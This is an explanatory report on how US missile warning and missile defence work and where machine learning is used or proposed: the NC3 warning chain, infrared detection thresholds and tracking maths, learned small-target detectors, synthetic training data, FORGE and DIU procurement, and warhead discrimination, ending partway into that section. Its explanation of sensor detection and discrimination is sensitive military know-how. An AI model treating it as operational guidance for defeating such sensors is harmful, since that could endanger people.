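# Machine learning in missile warning, missile defence, satellite navigation and reconnaissance

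## How does a missile warning travel from a sensor to a decision?

Missile warning means detecting a missile launch, establishing what kind of missile it is and where it is heading, and telling the people who must act. Missile defence means tracking the missile and trying to destroy it before it arrives. The two share many of their sensors. Both also rely on satellite navigation for position and precise time, and on reconnaissance satellites for images of launchers and bases before a launch. Armed forces are adding machine learning to all four. In machine learning, engineers fit the software's decision rule to example data instead of writing it themselves. The software's possible effects depend on where in the chain it is used and who acts on its output.

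The American warning chain is by far the best documented. It is part of a larger system called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, define NC3 as the people, equipment and systems that let the president make well-informed nuclear decisions that the forces can carry out. They count more than 250 components, from satellites to telephone lines. The system grew programme by programme from the 1950s on, without an overall design. It had to meet a requirement known as "always/never", which means that the weapons must always be usable when the president orders it and must never go off otherwise. Warning matters to both parts of this requirement, because a missed attack could destroy part of the force on the ground and a false warning could start a nuclear war.

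*Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Defense's 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, divides the process into surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment. This section follows those steps for a single hypothetical intercontinental missile launched from a silo in Eurasia across the Arctic toward North America.

### From heat to track

Burning rocket fuel gives off intense infrared radiation, and the first sensors to detect a launch are overhead persistent infrared (OPIR) satellites, which watch the Earth continuously for such heat. The United States now relies chiefly on the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), whose main satellites sit in geosynchronous orbit, turning with the Earth so that the same region stays in view. According to Cortino and Murphy, these satellites detect a launch within minutes of liftoff, in the boost phase, while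 the engines are still burning. At this stage the task is only to decide whether the heat source is a rocket, since wildfires, gas flares and sunlight glinting off cloud also show up in the infrared. Software sorts the detections first, and crews on the ground check what it reports.

Computers on the ground have to assemble raw detections from orbit before they are of much use. Successive sightings of the same hot point show its line of travel. That line and the length of the burn suggest what kind of missile it is, where it came from and roughly where it will come down. In this stage, called correlation, analysts and machines also compare each sensor report with the others and with intelligence about potentially hostile events. Combining data from several sensors into one track or assessment is called sensor fusion. In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026), a space-policy scholar who formerly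 advised the Pentagon, describes FORGE, a new ground system with which the Space Force means to improve fusion for its next generation of infrared satellites. He also recalls that in 2022 the Air Force's head of space procurement insisted that ground systems should arrive before the satellites or with them, which is sensible because satellites can't provide warning until a ground system can process their data.

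When the engines cut out, the missile coasts through space and the heat that revealed it is gone. Ground radars then take over. A radar measures the missile's distance directly by timing the echoes of its radio pulses, and a series of echoes gives a much better estimate of the point of impact than a few minutes of heat readings. The large American warning radars are in Alaska, Greenland, Britain, Massachusetts, California and North Dakota. The northern ones cover the short polar routes, and the Air Force built those in Massachusetts and California to detect missiles launched from submarines off the coasts. For the missile in the example, a radar in Alaska or Greenland would confirm that there is a solid object in flight and refine the forecast of where it will land.

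That confirmation matters more than the refinement because an infrared sensor and a radar work on different physics. A glint that deceives the satellite has no effect on the radar, and a fault in the radar produces no heat for the satellite to detect. Specialists use the term dual phenomenology for the safeguard that both types of sensor must report an attack before anyone treats it as confirmed. Outsiders cannot tell how binding it is. Hays describes it as a formal requirement and links later guidance to two false alarms in 1979 and 1980, but adds that the term appears in no unclassified government document. The U.S. Department of Defense uses softer wording in public, saying that two independent sources "help clarify the operational situation" and give the assessment the highest possible credibility. Hays also allows that an indication from SBIRS alone might be enough to wake the president.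 On that reading, a warning may reach the White House without confirmation, and confirmation determines how much weight it carries.

Radar confirmation is also unavailable from some directions. The United States has shut its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia. Hays argues that this leaves the country more exposed to missiles on southern paths, such as those launched from the southern oceans or weapons like the one China tested in 2021, which travel partway round the Earth before coming down. Satellites would report such a launch, but the large radars might not be able to confirm it until late in the flight.

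### From track to president

A confirmed track does not necessarily mean an attack, since it might belong to a test, a space launch, or a missile bound for somewhere else. In the official scheme, the officers at the warning stage study automated displays of missile events, then hold voice conferences with the sensor sites to judge whether the information is valid. These calls bring in people who know their own equipment and may have noticed something about it that no display shows.

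However much computing comes first, a designated officer judges whether a warning means an attack. For North America this is the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command for aerospace warning and defence. The U.S. Department of Defense states that the commander's judgment of the data counts as well as the data itself. For areas outside North America, the commander of U.S. Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, validates the missile warning. Hays traces a further safeguard to the Cold War, when NORAD detected and characterised attacks but a separate organisation, Strategic Air Command, would have carried out any response. This separation lowered the risk that a warning would lead straight to a launch.

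Meanwhile, more people join the call. Hays describes a series of escalating conferences. The early ones are for assessing the warning data. If the evidence of an attack grows stronger, a missile attack conference connects the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Strategic Command and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. A final kind of conference is for overseeing the sending of orders. Each follows a script so that information moves fast and someone records the decisions. Officers therefore have to decide whom to wake before any political leader knows of the warning, and an intercontinental missile leaves perhaps 15 to 30 minutes for the whole sequence.

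Only the president can decide whether to retaliate. According to Hays, he can order retaliation once the warning of a large-scale attack is unambiguous (launch on warning), after the first warheads have exploded, or after the entire strike. The United States deliberately leaves other countries uncertain about which it would choose. The choice affects how much depends on the software earlier in the chain, because only launch on warning relies solely on evidence from the warning sensors. A president who waits will have other evidence, including reports from the nuclear-detonation sensors aboard GPS satellites. An order to retaliate goes to the forces as a short encrypted message, sent by several radio and satellite routes at once.

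### Where missile defence, navigation and images join

Missile defence receives tracking data as soon as a track exists, well before anyone has decided whether to retaliate. The upgraded warning radars supply tracks for both warning and defence, as do sensors that the Pentagon acquired mainly for defence, such as the radars on Aegis warships and the transportable AN/TPY-2 radar. For the American homeland, U.S. Northern Command, whose commander also heads NORAD, decides whether to intercept, and that decision does not require the president's nuclear authority.

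Missile defence can tolerate far more error than nuclear warning. An interceptor fired at a harmless object wastes an expensive weapon and leaves one fewer for a real attack. A land-based nuclear missile fired at a country that has attacked nobody cannot be called back. Engineers may reasonably accept more automation in defence than in nuclear warning, but that distinction is hard to maintain because the two share sensors. Hays expects future software to allocate tracking tasks among American and allied radars of every kind, so that they work as one network. A machine-learning program introduced to help interceptors could then affect the track on which NORAD bases its assessment.

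The problem is wider than radar. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, stress that most NC3 systems serve both nuclear and conventional missions, which strategists call entanglement. Certification is one barrier against mixing the standards of the two. SBIRS has passed a formal process meant to ensure that it introduces no error or ambiguity into the nuclear chain, even in an extreme crisis. Hays points out that the larger constellations of cheaper satellites now joining the warning mission have not passed this process, and he leaves open how commanders should weigh their data alongside data from SBIRS. That question concerns how the data are fused and whether confirmation remains independent once software has merged the reports.

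Satellite navigation plays a less visible part. General Stephen Whiting, the head of U.S. Space Command, testified in March 2026 that precision navigation, missile warning and real-time intelligence all depend on space systems, according to *Leaders Say Nuclear Forces, Space Domain Paramount to National Security* (2026), published by the U.S. Department of War (the Department of Defense's secondary name since September 2025). These services can also depend on one another. Software can match two sensors' reports of one missile only if both carry the right time and position, and GPS is an obvious source of that information for ships and other mobile platforms.

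Reconnaissance images influence warning decisions mostly before a launch, by shaping what officers expect. An officer who has spent a week looking at pictures of dispersing launchers will probably read an ambiguous heat signal differently from one who has not. In a hypothetical crisis described by Hays, intelligence reports show Russia dispersing its mobile missiles and moving nuclear-capable aircraft forward, and the American warning system goes to its most sensitive posture before anyone has fired. The official scheme also lets intelligence, including images, corroborate sensor data at the warning stage, but a satellite that passes overhead at intervals is unlikely to contribute much in the minutes after liftoff.

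### Fixed rules and learned rules

Computers have been part of this chain from the start, which makes it harder to say whether nuclear warning uses artificial intelligence. In the 1950s the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), built to defend against bombers, used one of the first computer networks to link early-warning systems with the centres that controlled fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. After the Soviet Union acquired intercontinental missiles in 1957, the Air Force added a line of missile-warning radars and, from about 1970, the infrared satellites of the Defense Support Program, the forerunners of SBIRS.

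Automation in those generations meant fixed rules. A hypothetical rule might count any point brighter than a set level in several successive scans as a possible launch. Anyone with the code can read such a rule and see why an alarm went off. In machine learning, engineers supply many examples with the right answers attached, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the answers. The resulting rule isn't written anywhere in the code, so testers have to work out the program's behaviour from trials. For nuclear warning, those trials lack the most important case, because nobody has ever recorded a real intercontinental attack.

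People often talk at cross purposes about AI in missile warning because they confuse programmed rules with machine learning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a one-day unclassified workshop of thirty specialists, gives the clearest public statement of which kind the United States uses. It reports that the country uses "classic AI", meaning programmed rules, to fuse early-warning data from several command centres, and is "likely exploring" machine learning. The claim that AI already works in American nuclear warning can therefore be true even if it refers only to the same kind of software as SAGE. The participants also thought much of the present system was too old to support modern AI, and they ranked early warning among the low-stakes uses. That ranking is open to doubt because everyone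 further along the chain reasons from the merged data, even though the software that merges it makes no decisions about war.

Saltini and colleagues go further and consider it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is already being integrated. Their evidence is indirect: statements by Strategic Command, hints in official documents, and agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic work with the Department of Energy and its nuclear weapons laboratories. Those agreements concern research and the testing of language models. This weakens the inference, because a laboratory can test a model without anyone installing it in a warning centre.

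Official promises about such software often use two phrases. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. The clearest example is the release of American nuclear weapons, which requires the president's order. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. In its automatic mode, the Phalanx gun on warships can find, track and fire at an incoming missile while the crew supervises. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, promised in 2025 that a person would stay in the loop wherever an action is critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons, as Hays quotes him. The word "informing" seems to cover the warning chain, but if a program discards a heat source before any operator sees it, no person has approved that action.

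### Russia and China

Much less is publicly known about other countries' warning chains. Russia uses the same two kinds of sensor as the United States, infrared satellites and large ground radars, and China has been building both. Saltini and colleagues describe the Russian and American systems as vast Cold War inheritances that each link hundreds of sites under a single decision-maker and need modernising. China's system is simpler and has less old hardware, which they think lets it adopt new technology faster. Roll Call's *Senators worry about historically dangerous strategic threats* (2026) reports a Pentagon statement that China keeps missiles on launch-on-warning status. It also reports that China has 510 satellites for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, but that total does not show how many can detect a launch. A launch-on-warning posture requires sensors that leaders trust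 enough to act on, so the Pentagon's statement implies that China's leaders have that trust in theirs. However, the statement comes from a rival, and outsiders can do little to check it.

### Secrecy and the grades of evidence

The public record has large gaps, even for the United States. The government classifies its rules for certifying NC3 equipment and the official details of its alert levels. Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, who compared NC3 systems across countries, observe that most researchers in the field work outside the systems they study and can make only modest claims. They also regard open sources and documents released under freedom-of-information laws as indispensable, and independent analysis of that sort influenced policy during the Cold War.

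Three labels distinguish the grades of evidence. "Fielded" means that public documents show a system in operational service. SBIRS and the large warning radars clearly qualify, and so does rule-based fusion, though the public evidence for it is mainly the workshop summary. "In development" means that there is a contract, a test or a funded programme but no proof of service. This label applies to FORGE, and it applied to the four Next-Generation OPIR satellites that are to replace SBIRS in May 2026, when Cortino and Murphy reported that the first launch had slipped to that year. "Claimed" means that the only evidence is the word of an official or a vendor. Machine learning inside the American nuclear warning chain is so far only claimed, and Cotton said only that Strategic Command "will use" it to speed up human decisions.

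## How does software decide that a heat source is a missile?

In an image from an infrared warning satellite, a burning rocket appears as a shapeless bright dot. From geosynchronous orbit, nearly 36,000 kilometres up, each pixel covers so much ground that the missile fills only a tiny part of it, and the optics spread its light over a few neighbouring pixels. Because the dot has no outline to recognise, software has to judge it by how much it stands out from its surroundings, how it moves and how its brightness changes. Engineers wrote fixed formulas for all of this long before machine learning was practical, and a learned model usually replaces only one step of the older pipeline.

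The software has only the few minutes of the burn to identify a missile. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026), a study of interceptors in orbit, assumes that a long-range missile burns for three minutes. It also reports an estimate by the consultancy Booz Allen that the burn and the short ascent that follows take about five minutes in total.

### Removing the background

A raw frame mixes the heat of any rocket with heat from land and sea, sunlight reflected off cloud and random noise from the detector. The software first estimates what the frame would look like without a target, then subtracts that estimate. The simplest estimate for a pixel is its average over recent frames, or the average of the pixels around it. The sensor can also watch infrared bands that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb so strongly that little heat from the ground gets through. It then picks up fewer wildfires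 but detects a rocket a little later, because the rocket shines brightly in these bands only once it has climbed above most of the atmosphere.

A more elaborate method goes by the name of low-rank and sparse decomposition. Engineers stack a run of frames into one large table of numbers, D, and split it into three parts:

D = B + S + N

The background B changes slowly, so a few repeated patterns describe nearly all of it, which makes it "low-rank". The targets occupy very few pixels, so S is almost entirely zeros, or "sparse". N is noise. An optimisation program searches for the B and S that best fit these descriptions, without needing training examples. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 1,000 papers and lists 159 in this category. The method's weakness is that other things can fit the description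 of a target. A cloud edge that catches the sun for a few frames is also small and sudden, so it can end up in S along with the missile.

### Setting the threshold

Subtraction leaves each pixel with a residue, x. The software reports a detection when the residue is larger than a threshold:

x > μ + kσ

Here μ is the average residue where there is no target, σ is its standard deviation (how widely it scatters), and k is a number that the designers choose. Suppose that the scatter follows the usual bell curve and that a real source adds s standard deviations of signal. The two probabilities that matter are then

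P(false alarm) = Q(k)

P(detection) = Q(k − s)

where Q(z) is the chance that bell-curve noise lies more than z standard deviations above its average. Designers commonly fix the false-alarm probability they can tolerate and then take the rule that detects the most targets, which statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson criterion. Under these assumptions that rule is the plain threshold.

The effect of moving k is easy to work out for a faint source with s = 5, in an image of a million pixels:

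| k | False dots per image | Chance of detecting the source in one frame |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 1,350 | 98% |
| 4 | about 32 | 84% |
| 4.75 | about 1 | 60% |
| 6 | about 0.001 | 16% |

A low threshold catches nearly every such source but also produces many false dots, while a high one gives clean images but misses five sources in six. To reduce both kinds of error, designers have to increase s with a quieter sensor, a closer satellite or a better estimate of the background, because adjusting k reduces one kind only by increasing the other.

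For a large missile, the trade-off hardly matters, at least in theory. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026), a preprint on satellite design, applies the criterion with a false-alarm probability of one in a million (k = 4.75). It assumes that an intercontinental missile's plume has an intensity of ten million watts per steradian (a unit of solid angle). At geosynchronous distance, that gives a signal about 780,000 times the sensor noise, so designers could raise the threshold a thousandfold and still detect the missile. The hot airframe of an SR-71, a very fast reconnaissance aircraft, gives a signal 7.8 times the noise and a detection probability of 99.9%. An ordinary jet engine's signal is weaker than the noise, so the engine is almost never detected.

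These calculations use assumed values and treat the sensor's own noise as the only source of interference. Over broken, sunlit cloud, the background varies far more than the detector noise. The difficult cases are therefore dim sources, such as small missiles, against cluttered backgrounds, and bright sources that are not missiles. A learned model can help in these cases, whereas a simple threshold already finds an intercontinental missile in a clear scene.

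### From dots to a track

At one false dot per million-pixel image, a sensor taking an image every second would produce 86,400 false dots a day. The software discards most of them by requiring a dot to reappear. With k = 3, random noise pushes a given pixel over the threshold about once in 740 frames. If the noise in each frame is independent, the chance of this happening in three given successive frames is about one in 400 million. To allow for movement, the tracker predicts where each dot should be in the next frame, searches a small area around that point and corrects its prediction using what it finds. A dot that stays in the same place on the ground for an hour is probably a gas flare.

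The arithmetic assumes that false detections in successive frames are independent, but those caused by clutter aren't. A glint off high cloud persists from one frame to the next because the sun and the satellite have barely moved. Checking several frames therefore removes noise very well but reflections much less reliably.

When a source is too faint to pass the threshold in any single frame, the software can first add up the residues along every plausible path and then apply the threshold to the totals. Over n frames, the signal grows by a factor of n but the noise only by the square root of n, so a source at three times the noise reaches nine times the noise after nine frames. In his Air Force thesis, *Unresolved Object Detection Using Synthetic Data Generation and Artificial Neural Networks*, Sinn (2019) calls such filters the usual solution. He objects that they need a lot of processing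 power and time, and that nobody has tuned them to a particular satellite's surroundings.

### From a track to a type and a launch point

When a track moves like a rocket, software still has to identify which rocket it is. One clue is the curve of its brightness over time. The plume changes as the rocket climbs into thinner air, the light dips when one stage burns out and the next ignites, and the light ends when the last engine stops. Software compares this curve with stored curves for known rockets and reports the closest match. Stage timing and total burn time depend on the rocket's design, so two missiles of similar brightness may still have clearly different curves.

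The launch point is hard to estimate from a single satellite, which measures the missile's direction but not its distance. If two satellites watch the same missile, their lines of sight cross at its position. With only one, the software needs a stored flight profile that gives the rocket's height and distance travelled for each second of the burn. It tries different launch points, launch times and headings, computes the directions in which the satellite would have observed the rocket, and keeps the combination with the smallest total squared difference from the observed directions. It then predicts the impact area from the speed and heading at burnout. If the software has matched the wrong type of rocket, it uses the wrong profile, which causes errors in the launch point and predicted impact area until a second satellite or a radar corrects them.

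### What learned models replace

Sinn traces the idea of using neural networks, programs built from layers of adjustable numbers, for this problem to a 1989 proposal to replace one filter in the pipeline with a network. Research faded, then returned with deep learning in the 2010s. Bouwmans and colleagues attribute about 64% of the methods they review to deep learning, and they count 320 publications on small infrared targets for 2026, against 23 for 2017. At least 70% come from Chinese laboratories. The most prolific author works at a military university, the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha, though this doesn't show that the university's methods are in service.

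In the most common design, the network replaces both background subtraction and the threshold. It takes an image and gives each pixel a score for "target" or "background". The network can use patterns that no formula describes, such as how the edge of a cloud deck usually looks, to reject a dot that a threshold would pass.

Stumpp, Byrne and George (2024) ran the open test closest to missile warning, reported in *Point-Source Target Detection and Localization in Single-Frame Infrared Imagery* and first presented at a conference in 2023. They simulated images from a geostationary satellite, each 128 pixels square with exactly one target, and kept 161,000 of the harder ones. They measured difficulty as the target's peak signal divided by the standard deviation of the pixels around it, so cloud and other clutter counted along with sensor noise. They trained ten published networks on the same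 data. One failed to train, and the other nine found 82% to 84% of the targets to within a pixel, with 0.02 to 0.17 false detections per image.

The detection rates were close together because they depended far more on how hard the targets were to detect than on the network's design. Every network found nearly all the targets above a signal-to-clutter ratio of 10, and performance fell sharply for all of them below 5. The networks differed much more in their false alarm rates. Replacing the LSPM network with AGPCNet raised detection from 82.3% to 84.3% but more than quadrupled false alarms, from 0.028 to 0.120 per image. The researchers judged that the extra detections didn't justify the extra false alarms in missile warning. Even LSPM would report one or two false dots in a million-pixel image, which holds about 61 of these small squares. That is roughly as many as the plain threshold gives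 at k = 4.75, but LSPM holds that rate against clouds as well as sensor noise. What such a rate means for warning also depends on how rare attacks are, and every frame in this test contained a target.

A crew using a fixed rule can raise k to get fewer false alarms. But Stumpp and colleagues found that changing the confidence cut-off of their trained networks made little difference. To get a different balance of errors, engineers would have to switch networks or retrain, which they would not do during a crisis.

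More recent work is harder to compare because papers define the false-alarm rate differently. Stumpp and colleagues count false detections per image, whereas *Motion-Enhanced Nonlocal Similarity Implicit Neural Representation* (2025) uses the share of all pixels that a program wrongly marks, a common definition in the field. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) also uses the pixel measure to test detectors on shared sets of infrared pictures. In one of its comparisons, fourteen detectors wrongly marked between about 41 and 273 pixels per million, so the rate varied more than sixfold with the choice of model. The number of false alarms is lower than these figures suggest, because a single false dot can cover several pixels. Bouwmans and colleagues criticise the field's measures more generally for scoring results without gauging how difficult the images were. They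 conclude that no algorithm yet copes with all the main challenges at once.

Other groups try to detect the faintest targets by giving the network a sequence of frames. *Beyond Motion Cues and Structural Sparsity* (2025) tests one such network on images of space debris and on infrared sequences whose targets are less than three times as strong as the noise. By the formula above, a threshold at k = 4.75 would catch about one in 25 of these infrared targets in a single frame.

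Learned models can also help identify a rocket's type. *Machine Learning for Launch Assessment* (Dichter, 2021), funded by the Air Force Research Laboratory, uses altitude and speed data from the webcasts of 122 commercial rocket launches. Dichter's program takes up to 30 seconds of an unknown flight, from between 30 and 300 seconds after liftoff, and compares it with every stored flight. It stretches or compresses time so that rockets that do the same things at different rates still match, then classifies the flight by its three closest matches. It named the wrong manufacturer in 12.2% of trials and the wrong kind of destination (suborbital, low orbit or higher) in 12.0%. It did better with more observation, recognising 98% of suborbital flights from a single observation and all of them after 20 seconds.

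That last result would be valuable in a warning centre, where telling a space launch from a missile is a large part of the job, but it rests on nine suborbital launches, none of which was a missile. An intercontinental missile burns out at close to orbital speed, so it probably resembles the orbital launchers in this collection more than the suborbital ones. Dichter's program also uses altitude and speed, which a lone infrared satellite can't measure directly. He found that errors clustered in flights on unusual paths, because the program had no similar flights to compare them with and relied on less similar ones. A new missile on an unfamiliar trajectory would also have no similar flights for comparison.

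A network can also estimate where inside a pixel a target lies, which is useful because each pixel covers a large area. Stumpp and colleagues trained a small second model to do this, and it cut the average error by 72% compared with a standard method, to about 0.08 of a pixel. If a pixel were one kilometre wide, the error would fall from roughly 290 metres to 80. This may be the safest use of machine learning in the pipeline, since a poor estimate only makes the track less accurate and doesn't create or remove one.

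### Processing aboard the satellite

A satellite that runs the detection software itself can send down a short list of dots instead of every image, which saves time and radio capacity. But it has far less computing power than a ground station. The networks that Stumpp and colleagues tested had between 0.37 million and 31 million adjustable numbers. LSPM, the largest, processed about 129 small images a second on a data-centre processor. The researchers recommended the smallest network for limited hardware and left real-time operation on such hardware to future work.

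In September 2025, the Space Force was still at an early stage with more ambitious versions. In *Adaptive and Intelligent Space (AIS)* (2025), a call for small research projects, it asked bidders to assess the feasibility of intelligence aboard satellites and predictive threat analysis through literature reviews and simulation before anyone built a prototype. Civil satellites are further along. *Onboard Marine Anomaly Detection on Φsat-2* (2026) describes a model designed and trained for a small European satellite to look for algal blooms, sediment plumes and oil spills in its own images of the sea. Missing an algal bloom matters less than missing a missile, because the satellite may detect the bloom on its next pass.

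### Training without launches

Networks like these need thousands of labelled examples, but the launches that matter most have the fewest recordings. States test long-range missiles only occasionally, often from the same few sites, and keep the sensor data secret. A new missile may have flown once or not at all. Even a single good recording can take considerable effort. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that personnel in California launched a modified Minuteman II booster in August 2007 so that a research satellite could observe it and help scientists tell the exhaust plume from the rocket body. Mobility Engineering's *Air Force Expands Missile Signature Characterization Capabilities* describes a burner towed by an aircraft. Engineers change the mixture and flow of its fuel to imitate missiles of different sizes and propellants.

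The shortage extends beyond satellites. *Generating synthetic IR imagery* (2023), a paper on joint work by the U.S. Army and Lockheed Martin, describes adequate infrared training data as unavailable, especially for military uses. Researchers therefore generate their own. Both Sinn and Stumpp's team used ASSET, a simulator from the Air Force Institute of Technology that models the scene, the atmosphere, the optics and the sensor's defects. Sinn reports that it had 182 adjustable settings for the scenario and 13 for the moving objects. Simulation has an advantage over recordings because the target's exact position is already known, whereas people labelling dim dots by hand make mistakes. Sets of real images can also be small, and one widely used infrared set contains only 427 frames.

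A network trained on simulated images may fit the simulator better than the real sky. If simulated clouds have softer edges than real ones, the network may never have been trained to distinguish a sharp, glinting edge from a plume. Sensor noise also changes with age. Tests don't reveal such a fault when the training and test images come from the same simulator, as they did in the study by Stumpp and colleagues, so their 82% is best read as the performance to expect if real conditions match the simulation. Engineers call the mismatch between simulated and real images a domain gap. *Domain Adaptive Object Detection for Space Applications with Real-Time Constraints* (2025), which deals with recognising objects in orbit, attributes the loss of accuracy on real images to differences in lighting, background, texture and noise. In that study, adding a small set of labelled real images to the training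 data closed much of the gap. The Φsat-2 team also had no images from its camera before launch, so it trained on simulated data and treated the resulting scores as a first baseline, to check again once the satellite was in orbit.

Missile warning can follow that example only in part. Satellites record real clouds, fires and glints all day, so engineers can measure a new program's false alarms on live data before crews rely on it. They have few real launches to test it on, and those are mostly space rockets and scheduled tests, so they have to estimate how often it will miss a missile largely from simulation. If designers tune the program to reduce the errors they can count, it may raise fewer false alarms but miss more launches without anyone noticing.

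### What is in service and what is on order

The relevant American ground system is FORGE, which the Space Force is building in stages. Space Operations Command, which then ran the service's warning units, reported that the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted the second delivery for operational use on 23 September 2025. That delivery added mission data processing, the software that turns sensor data into detections and tracks, to hardware the squadron had accepted in April 2024. Space Systems Command, which buys the system, promises better sensor processing, longer tracking and faster detection. The contractor SciTec developed the processing software and also holds a $259 million award for the underlying framework, according to Space Systems Command's *USSF strengthens Missile Warning Mission with FORGE Enterprise OPIR solution effort award* (2025).

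None of these official announcements mentions machine learning, but the contractor, SciTec, does. In an October 2025 press release (SciTec, 2025), its executive director, Matt McHugh, said that FORGE processing delivers "AI/ML throughout the stack", along with advanced image processing and signal detection, and that the combination lets crews find stealthier threats sooner and follow them for longer. This is the most specific public statement that learned software already works in American missile warning, and it goes well beyond the Federation of American Scientists' workshop summary, which described the country as "likely exploring" machine learning. The processing software is fielded, but its use of machine learning is a vendor's claim, made in a sales announcement that names no step of the pipeline and gives no error rate. "Throughout" could cover anything from a clutter filter to a tool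 that predicts hardware faults.

In October 2026, Defense Daily's *Firefly Aerospace Says Space Systems Command Using FORGE for WFOV Satellite* reported, citing SciTec's parent company, that FORGE now uses data from an experimental wide-field satellite that the Space Force launched in 2022. Any learned component may need retraining when the sensor changes, because it was trained on another sensor's noise and pixel size. The Space Force has also retired its last two Defense Support Program satellites as it prepares to field a new architecture, according to *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 1 October 2026).

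Much of that architecture will fly in lower orbits. Brightness falls with the square of distance, and a heat source looks about 900 times brighter from low orbit, according to the satellite-design preprint. That could let a sensor detect a gliding hypersonic weapon, which is far dimmer than a rocket plume. But each satellite covers a small area for only a few minutes, so dozens of them have to pass tracks to one another. The ground also moves quickly through the view, which makes background subtraction harder. Space Operations Command says FORGE will support low-orbit constellations, but does not say how much of the detection the satellites will do themselves.

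Collins (2026), in *BAE Systems-Made Missile Tracking Satellites for Space Force Pass Preliminary Design Review*, reported in March that a first group of missile-tracking satellites should launch into medium orbit in late 2026. Ten more are to follow under a $1.2 billion contract, with deliveries from fiscal year 2029. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, also wants to demonstrate cheap commercial sensors in orbit that can track missiles and help tell warheads from decoys. It aims to do this within two years of February 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*.

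DIU's most ambitious request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, is a solicitation that closed on 24 September 2026. It calls for AI tools that merge video, satellite images, radar and other sensor feeds with classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated account of missile and space threats. DIU says it wants these tools because existing ones struggle to separate closely spaced objects and to keep threat models current. It accepts a delay of at most five seconds between the arrival of data and its display, and would prefer two. Five seconds is under 3% of a three-minute burn, but the limit excludes the time the sensor needs to collect the data and the time a person needs to read the result.

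Each alert is to include a confidence score, the reasoning behind the alert and the origin of its data. A score of 90% is useful only if about nine in ten alerts with that score turn out to be right, which engineers check by comparing past scores with outcomes. They could do this for space launches and test flights, but for attacks they would have to rely on simulated cases. DIU looks more favourably on bidders that can generate synthetic data.

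DIU also requires the alerts to support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". In an automated workflow, another machine can act on an alert without a person seeing it first, and DIU wants direct machine-to-machine links that feed automated command systems. It doesn't say which missions would use which workflow. So far DIU has only requested proposals, and there is no public sign of a contract. It gives exact figures for delay and data volume but none for false alarms or missed launches. Evidence of better accuracy than existing systems would set a bid apart, but DIU doesn't require it.

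## What does machine learning do in missile defence?

Missile defence starts from the tracks that warning sensors produce. Its software has to follow many objects at once, pick out the warheads among them and decide which interceptor to send at which object. For decades engineers programmed rules for these tasks, and researchers have since proposed replacing those rules with machine learning. Picking out the warheads, called discrimination, is the hardest task, and much of the long dispute over whether a country can defend itself against intercontinental missiles is about how well it can be done.

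The United States would rely today on Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) to protect its homeland from a missile attack. GMD has 40 interceptors in silos in Alaska and four in California. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by the American Physical Society, describes how it works. A fire-control centre uses tracking data from sensors to launch interceptors toward a predicted meeting point with the warhead. Each interceptor releases a kill vehicle 1.4 metres long, which destroys the warhead by ramming it. The kill vehicle's computer makes the final choice of target by comparing its infrared readings with stored information about how a warhead should look.

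### Keeping the tracks apart

After burnout, the last rocket stage, the warhead, scraps of insulation, debris from unburned fuel and any decoys coast together in what engineers call the threat cloud. According to *Space-based Missile Defense*, a missile with a single warhead can release the warhead and decoys immediately after the boost phase, so the defence may face the whole cloud from the start of the coasting phase.

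Tracking software predicts, searches and corrects here much as it does for the dots in a satellite's images. With many objects in view, it must also match each new detection to the right prediction. Prediction is fairly easy above the atmosphere, where gravity is almost the only force on the objects. Matching is harder, since ten tracks and ten detections can be paired in 3,628,800 ways.

Taking the nearest detection each time can produce the wrong pairing. Suppose the software predicts that object 1 will be at the zero mark on a line and object 2 at 3 kilometres, and the radar reports echoes at 2 and 6 kilometres. The closest match is object 2 with the echo at 2 kilometres, but this leaves object 1 paired with an echo 6 kilometres away, for a total error of 7 kilometres. Pairing object 1 with the nearer echo and object 2 with the farther one gives errors of 2 and 3 kilometres, a total of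 5, so it fits the detections better overall. Standard algorithms find the best overall pairing quickly, and others keep several possible pairings until later detections rule some of them out.

Matching a reading to the wrong object causes more trouble than a small error in position. If two tracks swap, the software attaches the warhead's earlier readings to a balloon, and the program that identifies the objects then works from a history that mixes the two. The American Physical Society stresses the need to observe the cloud of objects continuously, partly because tracking errors grow during any gap.

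Learned models could help match detections to tracks by scoring how well each detection fits a track in brightness and wobble as well as position. They could also help predict the path of a hypersonic glider, which steers inside the atmosphere and so doesn't follow the path that gravity alone would give it. Sensors are also improving. Two demonstration satellites launched in 2024 have shown they can track missiles and relay targeting data to interceptors, according to SOFX's *Nine Firms Now Building Golden Dome Command Layer as Pentagon Lifts Budget* (2026). This is evidence that the sensors and data links work, but it doesn't show whether the software that produced the tracks used machine learning.

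### Telling a warhead from a decoy

In *JASON on BMD Midcourse Discrimination (2010)*, Aftergood (2016) published the unclassified summary of a secret study by JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the U.S. government. The panel counted both debris and deliberate decoys among the harmless objects that the defence has to rule out.

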